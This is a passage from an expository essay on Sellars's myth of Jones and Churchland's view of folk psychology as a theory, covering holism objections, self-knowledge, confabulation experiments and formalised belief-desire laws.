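If a word's role includes all the inferences a person would draw with it, no two people use any word in exactly the same role. The strawberry picker infers "ripe" from "red". Her brother, who once got ill after eating red berries, infers "dangerous". On this view they mean slightly different things by "red", and since thoughts have the same kind of role as words, they also think slightly different things. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed this objection in a 1992 book. It threatens Jones's theory because he wants to make generalizations such as "people who think it will rain tend to take umbrellas", which are no use if no two people ever think the same thing.

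Fodor and Lepore also argue, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, that meanings combine in a way that conceptual roles do not. Anyone who understands "brown" and "cow" can understand "brown cow". But a farmer might believe that brown cows are dangerous without believing this of brown things or of cows in general. The inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" would then be part of the phrase's role for him, even though he could not have derived it from the roles of the two words.

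One way out is to count only some inferences as part of the meaning. "Red, so coloured" would belong, while "red, so ripe" and the farmer's inference would be mere opinions. This would answer both arguments. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism*, critics doubt that anyone can draw the line without reviving the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which the philosopher W. V. Quine attacked in 1951. Sellars would also have had trouble making each meaning depend on only a few inferences. In his 1962 essay he wrote that a framework of concepts is prior to its parts, and that people could not have built one from pieces that were already concepts.

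Rosenthal accepts that roles always differ but denies that this matters. We call two apples the same colour when we can see no relevant difference, though nobody expects them to match exactly. He argues that most differences between people's thoughts are too small to show up in behaviour or hinder communication, and that people often notice the ones that cause trouble. Pessin's *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (1995) likewise concedes that the problems exist in principle but argues that holists can avoid them in practice.

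A critic can ask what the similarity consists in. If "coloured" has a slightly different role for each of two people, the fact that both infer it from "red" does not make their uses of "red" alike. This would be a serious problem if inferences were all we could compare, but on Sellars's account a word's role also includes its connections to perception and action, which can be compared without relying on other words. The picker and her brother both say "red" when they look at the same berries, and both hand over the same ones when someone asks for the red ones. This answer is reasonable for "red" but much weaker for a word like "justice", which has no such direct connection with things people can see or pick up. The argument about "brown cow" needs a separate reply, since similarity between people does not explain how the roles of one person's words combine.

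### Is language too small a part of the mind?

Churchland objected to using speech as the model for thought. In his 1981 paper he pointed out that the brain is capable of vigorous activity before it learns any language, and that speaking is only one of many skills it acquires and among the most recent to evolve. He concluded that language is a peripheral activity that rests on something more basic, and asked why anyone should model the elements of cognition on the elements of human language.

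As it stands, this is not a strong argument. Theorists choose models because they are familiar, and a familiar thing is often a late and special product of what they are trying to explain. Billiard balls are a tiny and unrepresentative part of the physical world, yet they served well as a model for molecules. Churchland needs to show that thinking is too little like talking for speech to be a useful model.

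Infants and animals are his best evidence. A child cannot learn her first language by talking to herself in it. A dog that has learned to lift a gate latch behaves sensibly without words, which is the kind of fact Jones began with. If inner speech comes only with learning to speak, as Sellars's story allows, then Jones has explained sensible silent behavior only in people who can speak.

Jones can extend his theory to the dog by weakening the analogy with speech. Seeing the latch puts the dog in a state that leads it to push upwards, so the state plays part of the role of the sentence "The gate opens this way." But it doesn't lead to most of the inferences that a person would draw from that sentence. This is easier to accept on Rosenthal's reading of Sellars, in which Jones models thought on the content of speech but not on its grammar. Fodor held that thoughts are built from parts, as sentences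 are built from words, and one of his reasons was that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Rosenthal sees no good reason to expect this of creatures without language, and he suggests that people have the ability because they express their thoughts in sentences.

Churchland could answer that he objects to the content. Saying that the dog thinks the gate opens upwards still describes its state with an English sentence, and that sentence has logical relations that may correspond to nothing in the dog. "The gate opens upwards" entails that something opens upwards, but it is hard to say what would count as the dog drawing that conclusion. Adult speakers are different because they draw such conclusions aloud, and Jones can check what they go on to do.

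## Learning to report one's own thoughts

So far, Jones's neighbours can only infer thoughts from what people say and do. But people rarely find out what they themselves are thinking that way, so Sellars adds a step to the story involving two characters, Tom and Dick.

### Tom, Dick and Jones

Suppose Tom sees Dick glance at the clouds and silently carry his drying skins indoors. Jones has taught everyone to apply his theory to other people, so Tom says, "Dick is thinking that it will rain."

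Dick then applies the theory to himself. He can see, as Tom can, that he is carrying the skins indoors, and he concludes from this, "I am thinking that it will rain." At this stage he knows his own thoughts no better than Tom does, because both infer them from his behavior.

Jones now starts to train Dick to report his own thoughts. When Dick says "I am thinking that it will rain", Jones applauds if Dick's behaviour strongly supports the claim and frowns if it doesn't. Eventually Dick gets it right most of the time without first checking what he is doing. He has learned to make a non-inferential report, a statement that a trained speaker makes without working it out from evidence. Sellars acknowledges with the aside "need it have?" that the training might have failed, as it would if Jones tried to teach Dick to report how much iron is in his blood.

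Sellars doesn't explain why the training works, and Triplett and deVries call this part of the story "troublingly mysterious". *The Myth of Jones and the Mirror of Nature* (Garfield 1989) draws a distinction that makes it less mysterious. Garfield points out that someone who says "I believe that snow is white" is usually just talking about snow, and could leave out the first three words. He calls this professing a belief. Dick could therefore earn most of his applause without looking inside himself, by habitually putting "I am thinking that" in front of "It will rain" whenever he is ready to say that it will rain.

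This habit doesn't cover every case. A man may say he was just thinking the river had frozen, though of course it hasn't. He isn't claiming that the river has frozen, and he hasn't inferred the thought from his behaviour. Garfield accepts that in such cases people respond directly to their own inner state. How they do so is still unexplained, and seems to be a question for psychologists rather than Sellars.

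### Privileged access

Once Dick can do this, he can report thoughts he has while sitting still, when Tom has no behaviour to observe. Jones trained him only on cases where there was behaviour to check, but his neighbours have some reason to trust him on the others. Hikers similarly set an altimeter on a hill of known height and then rely on it on unsurveyed hills. Dick's reports become evidence for Tom, which is what privileged access amounts to in the story.

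Garfield calls this privilege merely pragmatic. People's reports of their own thoughts are more reliable than other people's guesses and need revising less often, but in any particular case Dick could be wrong and Tom right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that the authority of such reports, like that of reports of what we see, depends on their reliability. If Dick turned out to be no better than Tom at saying what Dick was thinking, Dick would lose his authority. On the classical view this could not happen, because a person's awareness of his thoughts does not depend on a track record.

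Training Dick doesn't change the connection between thoughts and behaviour. Sellars holds that the logic of the concept of thought makes behaviour evidence for thoughts, just as the logic of the concept of a molecule makes the behaviour of gases evidence for what molecules do. Someone who denied that carrying in the skins had any bearing on whether Dick was thinking about rain would not understand what "thinking" means. Sellars concludes that thoughts are private, but not absolutely private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the traditional problem of other minds "never really gets off the ground" for him.

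That is true of the sceptic who asks how behaviour could be evidence of thought. But the conceptual connection between behaviour and thought does not guarantee that there are any thoughts, because a concept can determine what would count as evidence for a posit even if the posit does not exist. Chemists who understood the word "caloric" knew that the warming of a spoon in hot soup counted as evidence for caloric, but there was no caloric.

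### The physicist and the particle

Brandom's *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation* offers a way to answer a defender of the classical view, who might say that Jones's applause works only because Dick was aware of his thoughts all along and merely lacked a word for them. Brandom argues that for Sellars, observing something takes two abilities: responding to it reliably, as a parrot can, and reasoning with what one says. Dick learned to reason with claims about thoughts when he applied Jones's theory to Tom and to himself, and the training adds the reliable responses. The training requires his thoughts to have a regular effect on what he says, but he need not already be aware of them as thoughts.

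Brandom distinguishes the theoretical from the observable by how we know about a thing. We can know about something theoretical only by inference, whereas we can also report something observable directly. The same thing can therefore be theoretical one year and observable the next. Sellars was making a similar point when he wrote that thoughts, as Jones introduces them, have a methodological purity and not a metaphysical one, since Jones leaves open what they are made of only because he doesn't know.

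Brandom's example is a physicist with a cloud chamber, a container of vapour in which a passing charged particle leaves a trail of droplets. A beginner sees a hooked trail and infers that a mu meson (now called a muon) has gone through. A trained physicist looks and says "mu meson" straight away. If a colleague doubts her, she can point to the shape of the trail, but Brandom denies that she must therefore have inferred the particle from the trail. The particle, the trail and the image on her retina are all part of the chain of causes that leads to her report. The report is about the particle because of what she takes the report to imply, for example that the thing reported is much smaller than a finger, which is not true of the trail.

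The same could be true of Dick. Perhaps he says "I am thinking that it will rain" partly because of some tension in his shoulders, or because the word "rain" runs through his head. He would still be reporting a thought, as long as he is reliable about his thoughts and knows what follows from having one.

Brandom's other example is Pluto, which astronomers posited to explain irregularities in Neptune's orbit and later saw through telescopes. The example is more awkward than he suggests, because Pluto turned out to be far too small to cause the irregularities. Dick might likewise be reliably reporting something real that only roughly fits Jones's description of a thought. His mistakes would also be harder to catch. A second physicist can look at the same trail, but nobody else can respond directly to Dick's thought, and if he never acts on it, others have little to check his report against.

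### Are these still theoretical concepts?

Sellars wrote that it would be "most misleading" to call concepts of thinking theoretical concepts, and that we can see exactly why from the story of Dick. The remark is odd in the founding text of theory-theory, though its importance depends on what he meant.

Sellars may have meant only that mental concepts are no longer purely theoretical, because people now use them to make direct reports. Triplett and deVries read him roughly this way, and the reading fits Brandom's definition. But it does little to protect thoughts from being discarded. A trained physicist can directly report mu mesons, so "mu meson" isn't purely theoretical for her either, yet all her reports of them would be false if there were no mu mesons.

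Garfield distinguishes between a word that began in a theory and a word that still gets its meaning from one. "Nervous" was once a technical term, and now people use it without knowing anything about nerves. Garfield thinks that the vocabulary of thoughts has likewise become part of what Sellars called the manifest image, the refined everyday conception of the world in which persons are basic. If so, people could go on talking about thoughts as they do now even if scientists refuted Jones's theory.

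The comparison with "nervous" is only partly reassuring. That word survived because people came to use it for things they could see and feel, such as trembling hands. But Jones's word was for an inner cause of behaviour, and Garfield himself wants to keep thoughts as inner episodes that explain what people do. Witches were not real, even though "witch" was also an everyday word and some people were sure they could tell a witch by looking at her.

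The bolder reading is that Jones only borrowed a scientist's way of reasoning. It has some support, since he adds new episodes in existing people and no new objects. But Sellars also says that thoughts are in people as molecular impacts are in gases. The text seems to fit best with a middle position, that the concepts start out theoretical and then acquire a use that theoretical concepts lack.

None of this makes Sellars a theory-theorist in the psychologists' sense. In developmental psychology, theory-theory is the claim that people detect thoughts, including their own, by tacitly applying a theory they acquire as children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "creative extension" of Sellars's proposal and says that he is not committed to it. In *Folk psychology, theories, and the Sellarsian roots* (2006), deVries examined what is true and what is false in calling Sellars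 the father of theory-theory. He held that Sellars's point about the status of psychological concepts can be separated from the empirical debate about how children come to use them.

The two views differ most clearly over self-knowledge. The psychologist Alison Gopnik argued in 1993 that adults infer their own beliefs, but are so practised at it that they seem to know them directly. Some of her evidence came from an experiment in which children opened a sweet box and found pencils inside. When the experimenter asked what they had thought was in it before they opened it, many three-year-olds said pencils. Children make the same mistake at about the same age when asked what another child would think. This is what one would expect if they used the same poor theory for themselves and for others, although some may just have forgotten what they had thought. Sellars can accept Gopnik's explanation,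 but he doesn't need it, since Dick, a character in his myth, reports his own thoughts directly, without any hidden inference.

### Could a new theory change what we notice?

On Garfield's account, introspection is theory-laden because people classify their inner states with concepts that first came from a theory. But it is not usually inferential. He makes an exception for a man who says, "I never realised it, but I must believe that my father wants to kill me," on the grounds that nothing else would explain his own behaviour. This man is investigating himself and drawing an inference, as an observer would. Garfield finds it ironic that people lose their usual authority in the very cases where they do investigate themselves.

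Churchland (1985), in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States*, draws the more radical conclusion that if people learned what to notice in themselves by learning the words that others used, they could learn to notice more with a better vocabulary. He compares a child who hears a symphony as one seamless voice with the same person forty years later, who conducts the orchestra and hears separate chords. A wine taster who knows some chemistry can divide what others call "red wine" into fifteen or twenty elements and estimate the amount of each. An astronomer can pick out red and blue giant stars without a telescope. Their senses have not improved. Churchland suggests that people who had mastered a finished neuroscience could similarly learn to report the dopamine levels in part of their brain, or how fast the cells in a particular pathway were firing.

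His examples make it plausible that training can sharpen introspection, but they don't show how far. The musician's ear already responded to the differences between the chords before the training. Whether people's dopamine levels have any distinct effect on what they are inclined to say is an empirical question, and they might turn out to have none, like the iron in Dick's blood. Shoemaker, in *Churchland on Reduction, Qualia, and Introspection*, is willing to grant that people might learn to make such reports in at least a "quasi-introspective" way.

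Mandik (2006) describes an objection based on the idea that experience is transparent. If someone looks at a blue square and then tries to examine her experience, she finds only blueness and squareness, which are features of the square and not of her brain. But Churchland's trained observer may not need to find features of her brain, as long as her brain state reliably causes her judgement about it and she understands that judgement. Someone could still refuse to call this introspection, but the dispute would be largely about the word.

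Garfield also accuses Churchland of bringing back the given. He thinks Churchland, like John Locke, pictures introspection as an inner sense that first shows us our states, which we then describe with whatever theory we have. This criticism seems unfair, at least to the 1985 paper, in which Churchland says that people would have to practise applying the new concepts without inference. Like the physicist who reports a mu meson, Churchland's observer wouldn't have to start from a more basic observation and then describe it in the new concepts.

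Garfield's point about professing is a better reply. When Dick says "I think it will rain," he is usually giving his neighbours a forecast and vouching for it. A report about his dopamine would tell them nothing about the weather. Even if neuroscience gave people a richer way to describe themselves, they would still need a way to say what they take to be true.

### Mistaken explanations of one's own choices

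Psychologists have found ways to get people to make confident mistakes about themselves. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether the position could have affected them, nearly everyone said no.

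In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such word pairs, the cues doubled the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

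Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as an outsider would, by looking for a plausible cause. They cited studies in which observers who had only read about a situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it. Before his training, Dick was likewise limited to an outsider's view of himself, because he had only the same evidence and theory as Tom.

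Critics thought some of these tests were unfair. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the experimenters had discovered the causes by comparing groups of people, while each participant knew only his own case. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers probably examined the stockings from left to right and compared each pair with the ones before. Position would then have affected their choice only by setting the order of the comparisons, so a shopper who said she had chosen on quality might have been right.

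Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the fifteen trials he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed the swap at once only 13% of the time, and no more than 26% of the time counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. The others usually explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

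The finding, known as choice blindness, has held up outside the laboratory. In 2010 Hall and colleagues reported a similar trick with jam and tea in a supermarket, where 180 shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. But Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) found that people can do better with help. They repeated the experiment with photographs, and an interviewer helped participants describe in detail how they had made some of their choices. Participants noticed 80% of the swaps involving those choices.

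These experiments mostly concern reports of causes and reasons, such as "I brought the skins in because I thought it would rain." Jones trained Dick only to report the thought itself, as in "I am thinking that it will rain." Dick could be very good at this and still be poor at saying why he did things. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know better than observers do what they are attending to, feeling and planning. In 1980 the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people who talk aloud while they solve a problem can accurately report what they are thinking, and that their reports become less reliable when an experimenter asks them to explain themselves.

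Reports of present thoughts are also much harder to test. An experimenter can arrange the stockings and record which photograph someone chose, but she cannot plant a thought in a person to see whether he reports it, as researchers have tried to do with language models. She has to rely on what he says and does. Even the man who wrongly believed he had chosen the photograph in front of him may have been telling the truth when he said he liked the face.

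## Stating the laws of everyday psychology

Jones's neighbours learn that thoughts cause speech and action, but Sellars never wrote down the principles by which one thought leads to another or to an action. Churchland wrote some of them down to show that anyone who explains another person's behaviour by her beliefs and desires is, knowingly or not, using an empirical theory.

### The argument that folk psychology is a theory

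Churchland starts from the fact that ordinary people are remarkably good at explaining and predicting what others do, normally by mentioning beliefs, desires, fears and perceptions. His next premise is that explanations presuppose at least rough laws connecting the behaviour with whatever explains it. He thinks predictions need such laws too, and so do claims about what would have happened otherwise, such as "If she hadn't expected rain, she would have left the umbrella."

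In *Matter and Consciousness*, Churchland (1999) illustrates why explanations need laws with a story about a laboratory assistant who notices that a metal bar has grown by a millimetre. The assistant is told that the bar was heated and that it is copper, but he understands only when he hears that copper always expands as it gets hotter. This completes the explanation, because the expansion follows logically from the law and the two facts about the bar. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model of explanation ("nomological" comes from the Greek word for law).

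Churchland thinks everyday explanations of behaviour work in the same way. Michael winces as he sits down to a meeting because he feels a sudden sharp pain, and he feels the pain because there is a tack on his chair. Each explanation depends on an unstated law. The first depends on the law that people who feel a sudden sharp pain tend to wince, and the second on the law that people tend to feel pain where something has just damaged their bodies.

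Churchland infers that people share a tacit grasp of a large body of such laws, which connect inner states with outside circumstances, behaviour and one another. Children acquire this grasp as they learn to talk.

Churchland's last premise is that mental words get their meaning from the laws people use to explain and predict behaviour. To understand "electric field" is to know the principles in which physicists use the term, which together specify what an electric field is and does. Similarly, someone who knew neither that injuries cause pain nor that people dislike it would not understand the word "pain". If the premise is right, mental words are theoretical terms, and folk psychology is a theory. Churchland found this so obvious that he thought it a mystery why philosophers had taken until the late twentieth century to notice.

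### Four laws and a longer one

Churchland's 1981 paper gives four sample laws. Below, ∀ means "for every", → means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". *x* stands for any person, and *p* and *q* stand for whatever might follow the word "that".

People who fear something want the opposite:

∀*x*∀*p* (*x* fears that *p* → *x* desires that ¬*p*)

People who fear that something will happen want it not to happen. This law doesn't mention behaviour, but an observer can use it to infer that a farmer who fears that frost will kill his seedlings wants it not to kill them. The observer may then use another law to predict an action from that desire, such as covering the seedlings.

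People who hope for something and discover that it is so are pleased:

∀*x*∀*p* ((*x* hopes that *p* ∧ *x* discovers that *p*) → *x* is pleased that *p*)

A girl who hopes that her friend has written, and then finds the letter on the mat, is pleased that her friend has written.

People draw simple conclusions from what they believe:

∀*x*∀*p*∀*q* ((*x* believes that *p* ∧ *x* believes that if *p* then *q*) → barring confusion, distraction and so on, *x* believes that *q*)

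A hiker believes that the ice is a foot thick, and that if it is a foot thick it will bear her weight. She therefore believes that it will bear her weight.

Finally, people do what they believe will get them what they want:

∀*x*∀*p*∀*q* ((*x* desires that *p* ∧ *x* believes that if *q* then *p* ∧ *x* is able to bring it about that *q*) → barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies, *x* brings it about that *q*)

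A man wants the room to be warmer, believes it will be warmer if he shuts the window, and can reach the window. He shuts it.

These laws cover all propositions, much as laws of physics cover all numbers, and Churchland made a good deal of the parallel.

He had already worked out the law about action more fully in a paper of 1970, "The Logical Character of Action-Explanations". As Campbell (1993), in *Reasons, Causes, and Eliminative Materialism*, sets it out, a person did A because he wanted a goal G if and only if:

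1. he wanted G;
2. he believed that doing A was a way for him to get G in the circumstances;
3. he did not believe that he had any other way to get G that he liked as much as A, or more;
4. he had no other want, or set of wants, that overrode this one;
5. he knew how to do A; and
6. he was able to do A.

To predict an action with the law, we infer it from these six conditions. Clauses 5 and 6 sound alike but exclude different cases. A burglar may be able to turn a safe's dial to the right numbers, but he doesn't know how to open the safe if he doesn't know the numbers. A champion swimmer with a broken arm knows how to swim across a river but can't do it.

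The third clause gives an odd result when someone has two equally good options. Suppose a woman has two umbrellas by the door and likes them equally. Clause 3 fails for both, so the law doesn't predict that she will take either one. The obvious repair is to count her action as "taking an umbrella", whichever one she takes, but then the prediction depends on how we describe what she does.

Churchland noticed a similar dependence himself. When someone boils water for coffee, boiling the water and raising its vapour pressure to a certain level are the same event. But if she has never heard of vapour pressure, it would be strange to say that she raised it because she wanted coffee. The law seems to cover an action only under a description the person could have had in mind.

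Other versions of the law differ in their conditions or their conclusion. Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, require the person to believe that the action is within his power, where Churchland's 1970 law requires that he be able to do it. The version in the textbook *Matter and Consciousness* concludes only that the person will try. If a man wants to move a boulder and wrongly thinks he can lift it, the 1970 law predicts nothing, Horgan and Woodward's law predicts that he will lift it, other things being equal, and the textbook version predicts, more sensibly, that he will try.

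### A worked prediction

Suppose Marta's brother is in a hospital across the bay, and her neighbour Paul wants to predict what she will do this morning. He can combine the law about belief with the 1970 law about action.

| Step | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| 1. Marta believes that it is Sunday. | She has lost track of the days. |
| 2. She believes that if it is Sunday, taking the ten o'clock ferry is a way for her to see her brother. | She has heard that the hospital has changed its visiting hours. |
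| 3. So, by the law about belief, she believes that taking the ten o'clock ferry is a way for her to see him. | She slept badly and never puts the two beliefs together. |
| 4. She wants to see him. | They quarrelled on Friday. |
| 5. She believes in no other way to see him that she likes as much or more. | A friend has offered to drive her. |
| 6. No other want overrides this one. | Her grandson has a fever, and she would rather stay with him. |
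| 7. She knows how to take the ferry. | It leaves from a different pier on Sundays, and she doesn't know which. |
| 8. She is able to take it. | The ferry is full. |
| 9. So, by the law about action, she takes the ten o'clock ferry. | If steps 3 to 8 are all true, this can fail only if the law is false. |

If Marta stays at home, Paul can conclude only that he was wrong about her or that one of the two laws is false. He would almost certainly suspect a mistake about Marta first, and philosophers disagree about whether anything could persuade him that a law is false.

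Paul could check several of these steps by asking Marta a question or two. Steps 5 and 6 are harder to check because they depend on everything else she believes and wants. Morton, in *Folk Psychology*, gives the example of someone who wants a small coffee and has enough coins for a machine that sells only large ones. Given what she believes and wants, it would make sense for her to buy a large coffee and drink half, to sell the other half, or to wait for someone else to buy a cup and offer to pay for half. Morton thinks that people don't work through such possibilities, but expect others to reason in the way that seems natural to themselves. If he is right, Paul gets past step 5 mostly by thinking about what he would do in Marta's place, and relies on the laws less than the table suggests.

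### Other minds as a hypothesis

Churchland also recommended his view because it promised to solve several old problems, including how anyone can know that other people have minds. On his account, Paul's belief that Marta has a mind is a hypothesis. Together with the laws, it explains and predicts what she does, and it deserves acceptance to the degree that it does this better than competing hypotheses. Paul can't deduce Marta's wish to see her brother from her walk to the pier, since she might have gone there to buy fish, but he doesn't need to. Nor does he have to argue by analogy with his own case. A Martian whose psychology was nothing like ours could accept the hypothesis about humans on the same grounds.

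Sellars's answer left open whether there are any thoughts. Churchland adds a test that the hypothesis could fail. However, the test can't rule out a rival hypothesis that makes all the same predictions, such as that Marta behaves exactly as the laws imply but has none of the inner states they describe. To reject that rival, Paul would have to appeal to something besides predictive success, such as simplicity.

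According to the simulation theory, a modern descendant of the argument from analogy, people predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the other person's situation and letting their own minds work out what to do. This seems to assume that other people are psychologically like oneself. Goldman (2013) replies that people need not believe this as a premise. They may have a habit of treating others as like themselves, just as they see a partly hidden object as a single thing without believing any principle about the continuity of its visible parts. If the habit is reliable, he argues, the beliefs it produces may count as justified.

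Churchland's view also turns the mind-body problem into a question about how well folk psychology will match a finished neuroscience. People who identify mental states with brain states expect a smooth match. Dualists expect none, because they think the mind is not physical. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, don't expect a smooth match either, because very different physical systems could share the same organisation. Eliminative materialists expect no match because they think folk psychology is too mistaken.

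### Where Churchland departs from Sellars

Churchland writes out the laws and treats them as parts of a single theory, whereas Jones had separate theories of thoughts and sensations. Churchland's list in *Matter and Consciousness* includes thirst, pain and anger along with belief and desire, and his 1981 paper describes the laws as one integrated body of lore.

He gives little evidence that it is integrated. People describe one another's states of mind, explain and predict actions, and anticipate them without speaking, as when a baseball umpire backs away before an angry manager reaches him. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, point out that different sets of principles might underlie these abilities. *The functions of folk psychology* likewise notes that the whole debate assumes one mechanism serves both prediction and explanation. If there are several sets of principles,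 scientists could refute some without refuting the others.

Churchland departs most from Sellars in his readiness to discard folk psychology. He complained that it explains almost nothing about sleep, memory, mental illness or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. He also argued that it has hardly improved since Sophocles and that its categories don't connect with those of biology and neuroscience. He compared it to alchemy at the time chemistry was taking shape.

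Horgan and Woodward answer that no one had reason to expect a theory of ordinary actions to explain sleep as well. Early students of optics made the mistake of demanding that one theory explain both light and the workings of the eye and mind. Horgan and Woodward also think that folk psychology has improved; for example, people now appeal more readily to unconscious motives. And they argue that even if the categories of folk psychology don't match those of neuroscience, each particular belief could still be some event in the brain. Their first reply seems convincing, since catching a ball and deciding to visit a brother may have little in common, but it doesn't show that folk psychology is right about the actions it does explain. Churchland claimed in 1981 only that elimination was a serious possibility.

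### The objection that nobody cites the laws

When someone asks Paul why Marta is at the pier, he says, "She wants to see her brother." He mentions no law, and if anyone asked him to state his theory of the mind, he wouldn't know what they meant. Jones, by contrast, stated his theory and taught it. Stich and Ravenscroft think that if we had all learned an explicit theory like Jones's, we would sometimes discuss it and appeal to its principles.

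According to Morton, philosophers and psychologists overwhelmingly agree that there is no theory of everyday psychology that adults could put into ordinary words and teach to children. The main reason is that nobody can say in enough detail when people will expect a stronger motive to prevail over a weaker one. Churchland's 1970 law has this gap, because its fourth clause relies on one want overriding another without explaining when that happens.

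Churchland answered part of the objection by arguing that spoken explanations are only sketches, in which people supply the one fact they think the hearer lacks. If someone pressed Paul as the assistant pressed the physicist, he might eventually say that people generally visit those they love when they can. This explains why Paul doesn't mention the laws, but not why he can't state them in full.

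Defenders of the theory appeal to tacit knowledge. English speakers know that "the big red barn" sounds right and "the red big barn" doesn't, though few could state the rule. Stich and Ravenscroft suggest that folk psychology may be similar. Most people will readily agree that if someone believes all scorpions are poisonous, and learns that Henry's pet is a scorpion, she will typically come to believe that Henry's pet is poisonous. They would agree to far too many similar generalizations to have memorised each one, so they probably rely on a smaller number of abstract principles, some of which they might not understand if they saw them written down.

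This is a good reply to the objection, but it creates two problems for Churchland. First, if the principles people use are hidden from them, his written laws may only summarise what people are willing to say, and refuting that summary would not refute the hidden theory. Second, people might anticipate one another's behaviour by following something like a recipe. Jerry Fodor imagined a little man in the head who ties our shoes by reading instructions such as "take the left free end of the shoelace in the left hand". Instructions can work badly but can't be false, so if people rely on them, an eliminative materialist has no false theory to reject.

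Another reply is that people can explain an event by its cause without knowing any law, even tacitly. Campbell recounts the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* and the resulting catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. The event reported in the *Times* caused the one reported in the *Tribune*, but there is no law about events reported on those pages. Davidson thought it only slightly less absurd to look for a law about hurricanes and catastrophes. He required only that some law cover the two events under some description, perhaps a purely physical one. So Paul can be right that Marta went to the pier because she wanted to see her brother, even if he has no grasp of any law.

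This defends Paul's explanation but weakens Churchland's argument. Even if every explanation presupposes that there is a law, it doesn't follow that the person giving the explanation knows it. Churchland later gave up the deductive-nomological model. According to Campbell, he objected that it represents knowledge as a set of sentences and so inherits a basic assumption of folk psychology. McCauley (2013), in *Brainwork*, reports that Churchland's new account of knowledge and explanation relied on the activation of prototypes in neural networks. Churchland still held that the generalizations of folk psychology were causal, but he could no longer argue for them from the premise that to explain something is to deduce it from a law.

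Prediction gives him a better argument. Before Marta took the ferry, Paul expected her to take it, and he needed some basis for that expectation. He may have used a theory, but he may instead have used simulation. Morton describes a driver who sees a deer run out in front of the car ahead. She expects the other driver to brake and swerve because that is what she would do, and she needs no law about how drivers decide. She does need to know some things, for instance that the other driver can see the deer. If she knows that he hates deer more than he loves his car, she also has to allow for that.

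Morton suggests, though he calls this speculative, that people combine simulation with practical tips about when it works and with a small core theory. The core theory includes states that represent how things are, states that aim at how things should be, and some process of reasoning that leads from these to action. This would make Churchland partly right, but the theory would be much thinner than the one he wrote down. Morton's core theory doesn't specify how people reason, and leaves wishful thinking as likely as logic, so it would not include the law that people who believe *p* and "if *p* then *q*" tend to believe *q*.

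## Propositions compared with numbers in physics

Another reason Churchland called folk psychology a theory was that he thought its laws had the same form as those of mathematical physics, with propositions in place of numbers. He hoped to show that being about things does not set beliefs apart from everything physical, although it had seemed to.

### Two laws side by side

A physicist describes a car by completing phrases such as "has a mass in kilograms of …" and "has a velocity of …", which Churchland suggested calling "numerical attitudes". Adding a number turns each phrase into a specific description of the car. In the same way, adding a proposition turns "believes that …" into a specific description of a hiker. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and an English sentence and its French translation can express the same one. Relations between the numbers or propositions explain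 relations between the things they describe. A car of 1,200 kilograms has twice the mass of one of 600 because 1,200 is twice 600, and two hikers disagree about the ice because the propositions they believe contradict each other.

His example from physics is the law that connects force, mass and acceleration:

∀*x*∀*m*∀*f* ((the mass of *x* is *m* ∧ the net force on *x* is *f*) → the acceleration of *x* is *f*/*m*)

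It matches his law that people draw simple conclusions from what they believe.

| | Force law | Inference law |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | any body *x* | any person *x* |
| Abstract objects | numbers *m* and *f* | propositions *p* and *q* |
| Conditions | the mass of *x* is *m*, and the net force on *x* is *f* | *x* believes that *p*, and that if *p* then *q* |
| Relation it relies on | *f*/*m* is the result of dividing *f* by *m* | *q* follows from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" |
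| Result | the acceleration of *x* is *f*/*m* | *x* believes that *q* |
| Stated exceptions | none | confusion, distraction and so on |

If the car has a mass of 1,200 kilograms and a net force of 2,400 newtons acts on it, it accelerates at 2 metres per second per second. The physicist works this out by dividing 2,400 by 1,200, but nothing in the car does the division. An observer can likewise work out what follows from the hiker's beliefs without supposing that she has sentences in her head. But unlike the car, the hiker can also work this out herself and get it wrong, so only the law about her beliefs needs an exception for confusion.

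A sentence such as "the ice is thick" is not normally a name, so it seems unsuited to take the place of a numeral. Churchland proposed treating it as a name when it follows "believes that". "If … then" would combine two such names into a longer one, much as the plus sign combines "7" and "5" into "7 + 5". He mentioned other ways to handle the grammar and didn't think his argument depended on the choice.

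Belief had long puzzled philosophers because of its unusual logic. If Marta kicked a ball, a ball existed, but some nineteenth-century astronomers believed that a planet called Vulcan orbited inside Mercury, although no such planet existed. On Churchland's account, intentionality is a structural feature of the vocabulary we use for mental states, not a mystery of nature. We identify the astronomers' state by means of a proposition about Vulcan, which we can do whether or not the planet exists.

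The comparison with numbers explains the form of belief reports better than it explains belief. The astronomers' belief was itself false, and physics has no equivalent, because a thermometer reading can be wrong but a temperature can't. The comparison therefore doesn't explain how a brain state could be false.

### What a measurement preserves

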